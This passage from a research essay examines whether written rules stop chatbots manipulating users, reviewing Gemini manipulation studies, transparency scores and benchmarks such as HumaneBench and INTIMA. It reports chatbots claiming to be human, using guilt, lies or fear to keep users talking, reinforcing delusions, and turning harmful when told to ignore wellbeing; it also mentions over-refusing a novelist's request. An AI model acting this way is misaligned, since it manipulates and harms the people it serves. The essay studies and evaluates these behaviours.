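But these raters were reading other people's conversations. Participants in Kirk's trial, who talked to the chatbot themselves, liked the moderately relationship-seeking version best. The difference supports the worry that members of the public judging transcripts may condemn warmth that the person in the conversation values. It also means that *CompanionSim* can't show which behavior creates attachment.

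The same separation is possible in live conversation. In the experiment described in *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025), some chatbots expressed sadness and self-blame and others did not, independently of whether they had a human name or used emojis. A trial that settled the matter would do this over several months, with three independent random assignments:

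- whether the chatbot claims feelings, so that one version says "I was worried about you" where the other says "That sounds like a hard week";
- whether its manner is warm or businesslike;
- how many minutes a day people may use it.

A further group would have no chatbot. With 2,000 people in the chatbot groups, each main comparison would be between two sets of about 1,000 people, which is normally enough to detect a difference of an eighth of a standard deviation. Testing whether claimed feelings do more harm in a warm chatbot than in a businesslike one would take several times as many people. The researchers should record how participants feel and what they do, including whether they end a chat when they say they will and how often they see friends. They would also need safeguards for lonely participants, who matter most to the result and could be harmed most.

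If claims of feeling kept people talking or away from their friends when warmth and time were equal, there would be a strong case for extending Sparrow's ban on such claims to adults who use today's chatbots. If warmth alone had this effect, a chatbot could obey the ban and still make people dependent, so a rule would have to address time spent talking and how the chatbot handles goodbyes instead. If neither had this effect, the remaining complaint would be that the chatbot asserts something its developer can't support, which an ordinary honesty rule could address.

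## Does a written rule change what a chatbot does?

A rule against pleading with people who say goodbye is useless if the chatbot still pleads with them. A skeptic could defend developers that have no rule against manipulation by arguing that chatbots learn from examples and feedback, so a sentence in a public document changes nothing. Comparing chatbots that have such a rule with chatbots that don't could test this, but outsiders often can't tell which chatbots have one.

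### Four reasons for silence

A developer's published documents may lack a rule on manipulation for any of four reasons, and each should leave some evidence that outsiders could look for.

| Reason for the silence | What an outsider might see | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| No rule exists | The behavior varies between model versions, and the company can't name a standard when somebody reports a case | Meta's chatbots telling users they were real people |
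| A rule exists, but the company hasn't published it | The chatbot avoids the conduct however users ask, or the company calls a reported case a breach of its policies | Meta's later ban on romantic role-play with minors, which became public through Business Insider |
| The company thinks a broader rule covers it | The chatbot avoids false claims but still uses guilt or loneliness when the facts are true | xAI's ban on misleading the user |
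| The company wants the conduct | The chatbot's instructions ask for it, or it continues after complaints | xAI's instructions for Ani |

Reliance on a broader rule is the easiest of these for outsiders to test. A researcher could play Vera, whose chatbot lied to stop her from canceling, and then Martin, whose chatbot used true but discouraging facts to keep him from choir practice. If a chatbot never lies to Vera but often discourages Martin with true facts, its developer is probably relying on an honesty rule.

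If the chatbot treats both of them well, the researcher still can't tell whether it has an unpublished rule or learned to behave this way in training. Consistent good treatment is some evidence of a rule, since the Sparrow data showed that models readily claim feelings and relationships. The company's reaction to a reported case may reveal more. Meta's spokesman called the leaked passages on children inconsistent with the company's policies, which makes sense only if Meta had policies on the subject. A quick fix is weaker evidence, because a company may change a chatbot to end bad publicity without adopting any rule.

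It is hardest to show that a company wants its chatbot to manipulate people when nobody has written that down. A company can reward replies that keep people talking without ever mentioning guilt or pleading. Its internal documents would then contain no rule or instruction about these tactics, and an outsider would have to infer the company's aim from what it measures and what it leaves unchanged.

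### What developers disclose about behavior

Stanford's transparency index records how much AI developers make public. Its December 2025 edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score was 41, down 17 points from the year before, although the researchers had made several questions stricter.

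Four of the questions concern behavior. They ask whether the company discloses:

- what the model may and may not do;
- how the company wants the model to respond;
- the system prompt for at least one product;
- the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

Anthropic got all four points. OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Amazon got three, Alibaba two and Mistral none. Microsoft and Cohere declined to take part.

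Companies with the same score lost points on different things. Google lost the point on the system prompt after answering "We do not disclose this" in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*. Meta and xAI got that point but lost the one on what the model may and may not do. In the *xAI Transparency Report*, Stanford CRFM's reviewers found it unclear whether xAI specifically prohibited any behavior. Stanford CRFM gave Meta's Llama 4 no point because Meta hadn't explained how it applied its safety filter to the model's output. The leak in August 2025 showed that Meta had more than 200 pages of rules on what its chatbots could do.

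These scores don't show whether a company has a rule on manipulation. Google earned its point on permitted and prohibited behavior with a list of harms, such as harassment and dangerous content, that doesn't include manipulation. A company could also earn that point by stating that its model has no restrictions. OpenAI, which has an explicit clause on manipulation, got the same total as Meta, whose leaked standards did not stop chatbots from claiming to be human. By contrast, all 13 companies disclosed what users may not do with their models.

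Regulators can push companies to write about manipulation. Wan and colleagues connect Google's mention of harmful manipulation in its frontier safety framework with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which lists such manipulation as a systemic risk. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with EU law. Wan and colleagues describe an influence on what Google writes, which isn't evidence of how Gemini behaves.

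### What happened when researchers told Gemini to manipulate

Google DeepMind has tested how instructions affect manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant gave an opinion on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or rated two invented food supplements. About a third then read cards that favored one side. The others had at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them in one direction.

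The researchers wrote two versions of the model's instructions. One told Gemini to use specific manipulative tactics. The other gave it the hidden goal but no tactics, and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.

Another language model then searched the conversations about public policy for eight tactics, including guilt, fear, false urgency and making people doubt their own perception. Gemini used at least one tactic in 30.3% of its replies when its instructions asked for manipulation, and in 8.8% when it had only the goal. So written instructions can change how often a model manipulates people.

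The study is less useful for judging how much a rule against manipulation would help, because no group had one. Both versions of Gemini also had a hidden goal, which an ordinary assistant shouldn't have. One set of instructions asked for tactics while the other forbade deception, so the gap can't be attributed to either instruction alone.

The 8.8% figure is more useful for someone writing rules. If each reply independently carried that risk, someone who received five replies would have about a 37% chance of encountering at least one tactic. The most common tactics in both versions were fear, guilt and maligning other people, none of which requires a false statement. Instructing the chatbot not to deceive therefore left a good deal of manipulation in place, as Martin's case would suggest.

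### More tactics did not reliably mean more influence

In conversations about policy, both versions of Gemini changed opinions more than the cards did, and the two versions did not differ significantly from each other. In finance, the version with manipulative instructions was better at strengthening a preference people already had, but no better at reversing one or at getting people to invest their bonus. In health, it reversed more preferences than the cards or the other version. The version with only a goal strengthened fewer health preferences than the cards did.

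Results in one subject did not reliably predict results in another. Gemini was most effective on money, less on policy and least on health, and results in India usually differed from those in Britain and the United States. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safeguards on medical subjects may have made it less engaging, since participants found it more repetitive and less helpful there. The health cards, presented as reviews from a focus group, were also unusually persuasive. A developer that tested a manipulation rule only on political conversations therefore couldn't assume the rule would work on health, let alone on companionship, which the studies did not cover.

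People were less likely to move in the intended direction when Gemini appealed to guilt or fear. Gemini may have used guilt mainly with people who were already resisting, so this doesn't prove that guilt backfires. But it means a rule could make a chatbot treat people better without making it less influential. That would be a clear gain for anyone who cares about process harm, and a smaller one for a developer that considers only outcomes.

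King warns that behavior in a controlled experiment doesn't necessarily predict behavior in real use. The participants knew they were in a study, and the supplements and funds did not exist.

### Tests that compare developers

OpenAI and Anthropic have explicit rules about manipulation and most other developers don't, so testing all their models might show whether having such a rule is associated with better behavior. Several groups have run tests like this, though for other purposes.

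*DarkBench* (2025), from Apart Research and the evaluation group METR, uses 660 prompts to test chatbots for dark patterns, meaning design that steers people against their own intentions. The six patterns include trying to keep users talking, sycophancy and seeming human. The models tested include GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B. Developers have since replaced these models several times, so the results are out of date, but the prompts would still be useful for testing new models.

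Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) study companionship in *INTIMA*. They wrote 368 prompts based on psychological theories and users' accounts, and classified each reply as neutral, encouraging companionship or maintaining boundaries.

HumaneBench, from the group Building Humane Technology, tests whether models protect users' wellbeing. ForkLog's *GPT-5 passes human well-being test, Grok 4 fails* reports that all 15 models behaved acceptably under normal conditions, but 10 began to act harmfully when testers told them to disregard human interests. Rumage (2025), in *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?*, says the harms include exploiting users' attention and building dependency.

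In April 2026, psychologists and psychiatrists at the City University of New York and King's College London published a test of how chatbots respond to delusions. They based a simulated user, Lee, on published case studies and advice from psychiatrists. According to Futurism's *Hammer of Witches*, Lee was depressed and withdrawn but had no history of mania or psychosis, and the conversations built on one central delusion. A chatbot that confirms such a delusion is being sycophantic.

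The table shows the results by developer. The HumaneBench results come from TechCrunch's *A new AI benchmark tests whether chatbots protect human well-being*. For the delusion study, the list of models comes from 404 Media and the findings come from OECD's *AI Chatbots Found to Reinforce Delusions and Encourage Harmful Behavior* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents.

| Test | OpenAI and Anthropic | Other developers |
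|---|---|---|
| INTIMA, August 2025 | o3-mini and Claude 4: replies encouraging companionship were much more common | Google's Gemma 3 and Microsoft's Phi-4: the same |
| HumaneBench, late 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 kept behaving well when told to disregard wellbeing | xAI's Grok 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash were among the models that got much worse |
| Delusion study, April 2026 | GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 responded more safely; GPT-4o often reinforced delusions | Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro often reinforced delusions |

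HumaneBench gives the best evidence that written rules change what chatbots do, because the only four models that held up in its tests came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that have such rules. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash tied for the lowest score, −0.94, on respecting users' attention and being transparent and honest. On long-term wellbeing, GPT-5 scored 0.99 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.89.

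INTIMA, by contrast, found that Claude 4 and o3-mini encouraged companionship far more often than they set limits, as did the models from Google and Microsoft. Encouraging companionship isn't always manipulative, and Kaffee and colleagues value emotional support as well as boundaries. Still, a written rule evidently hadn't made Claude 4 or o3-mini reserved.

The delusion study's results are mixed. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did better than Grok and Gemini, but GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was among the worse performers. Whether a company has a written rule can't by itself explain a difference between two of that company's models. Gemini 3 Pro also did poorly, although Google said that same month that it had trained Gemini not to reinforce false beliefs. The training may have reached the app after the researchers ran their test, or it may not have worked well enough.

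All the models in the table have successors, so these results don't show how the companies' latest chatbots behave. Two newer tests help a little. MIT Media Lab's *Whether AI supports mental health or encourages harm?* found that models behaved helpfully in 69% of evaluations but avoided harmful behavior in only 53%. Models were most often weak at supporting users' own learning and agency, and even the top-ranked models did poorly on some parts.

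*Beyond Small Talk* (2026), from October, applies INTIMA's ten measures to conversations in which a simulated user confides in a chatbot. Its main analysis covers four: flattery, seeming human, isolating the user and trying to keep them talking. The last two match techniques listed in Washington's law, so this test is closer to a manipulation rule than a general measure of companionship.

### Why these comparisons can't isolate the rule

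A company that cares about manipulation will probably write a rule against it, hire people to test for it, collect better training examples and release models more cautiously. If its chatbot behaves well, any of these could be the reason. The rule might only reflect the company's priorities.

HumaneBench shows why it is hard to tell whether a written rule changes a model's behavior. Some models kept behaving well even when instructed to disregard users' interests. They may have done so because of a rule on manipulation, or because their developers had trained them to resist harmful instructions of any kind. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, contains rules that no business or user can switch off. xAI found that Grok 4.20 followed system prompts, including bad ones, more faithfully than earlier models did. A model that does this would do badly on HumaneBench even if its developer had a good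 rule on manipulation.

A company that sells mainly to programmers has less reason to reward replies that keep a lonely person talking than a company that sells companion chatbots does. Researchers also often test a model without the system prompt that the company adds in its own app, so someone who talks to Ani gets a very different chatbot from the Grok that a benchmark measures.

Test design also affects the rates. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative tactics in conversations with simulated users than in those with real people, so tests that rely on simulated users may exaggerate the problem. Grok 4.1 endorsed delusions in 8% of cases in xAI's own scenarios, but the April study found that a version of the same model did so often.

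The AI models that mark the replies can also be wrong. Kaffee and colleagues used a single judge, while *Beyond Small Talk* used three and took the majority label of low, medium or high. All three gave different labels in only about 1.6% of judgments, compared with 22% if they had picked labels at random. Using three judges makes the marks more stable, but all three can make the same mistake, such as taking flattery for kindness.

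### The clean test

To measure what a clause does, researchers would have to train the same model with and without it. Huang and colleagues came close when they compared the public's constitution with Anthropic's, but the two lists differed in dozens of ways, and the tests did not cover manipulation. A better experiment would change one rule:

1. The researchers write a behavior document that bans manipulating the user. They make a second copy without the ban, and a third in which an unrelated rule of the same length, perhaps on formatting, takes its place.
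2. They train one starting model on each version, using the same data, settings and practice conversations. These must include people who say goodbye, hesitate over a purchase or describe being lonely, because otherwise the ban has nothing to act on.
3. They repeat the training several times for each version, since two runs on identical documents can produce slightly different models.
4. They try every model on new conversations under three system prompts. One is neutral, one sets a sales target and one orders the model to manipulate.
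5. People who don't know which model wrote a reply mark the manipulative ones. They also mark harmless requests that the model refused, such as a novelist's request for a sinister salesman's speech.

The testing would be fairly cheap. Suppose the model without the ban manipulated people in 8.8% of its replies, as Gemini did when given only a hidden goal. The researchers would need about 500 replies per version, each from a separate conversation, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop by half. Repeated training would cost more, but they could use a small open-weight model and repeat only the last stage, in which the model learns how to behave. Outsiders could therefore run the experiment without a developer's permission, although a small model might respond to a rule differently from a large one.

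It would be quicker for a developer to put the ban in the system prompt and skip the training. TechCrunch reports that in a similar test, HumaneBench, every model scored higher when told to prioritize wellbeing. xAI likewise found that an instruction to be honest reduced lying in Grok 4. These results are good evidence that a written instruction can improve a chatbot immediately. But most of the HumaneBench models turned harmful when the instruction changed. A ban in a prompt therefore protects users only while the operator leaves it there, though training might make the protection last.

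The result could favor either side. If the model without the ban behaved just as well, the rest of the document or the practice conversations would explain its good behavior, and a developer could reasonably rely on a broader rule. If the ban helped under the neutral prompt but failed when the model was ordered to manipulate, the developer would need to train the model to put the ban above a business's instructions. If the ban reduced manipulation but the model also refused the novelist, the developer would have to write an exception or decide whether the reduction was worth the refusal.

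The experiment would miss one way a written rule can work. Employees can test a model against the rule and object when the model breaks it, and outsiders can hold the company to it. A published rule might therefore improve later models even if it had no measurable effect on the first model trained with it.

Microsoft may soon make a rougher test possible. It plans to use a revised version of its draft code to guide its own models from 2027. If that version bans manipulating users, outsiders could run the same conversations with the last model before the change and the first one after it. Microsoft will surely change other things about its models at the same time, so the comparison would be much less reliable than the clean experiment, but it would keep the developer the same, which the existing benchmarks mostly don't.
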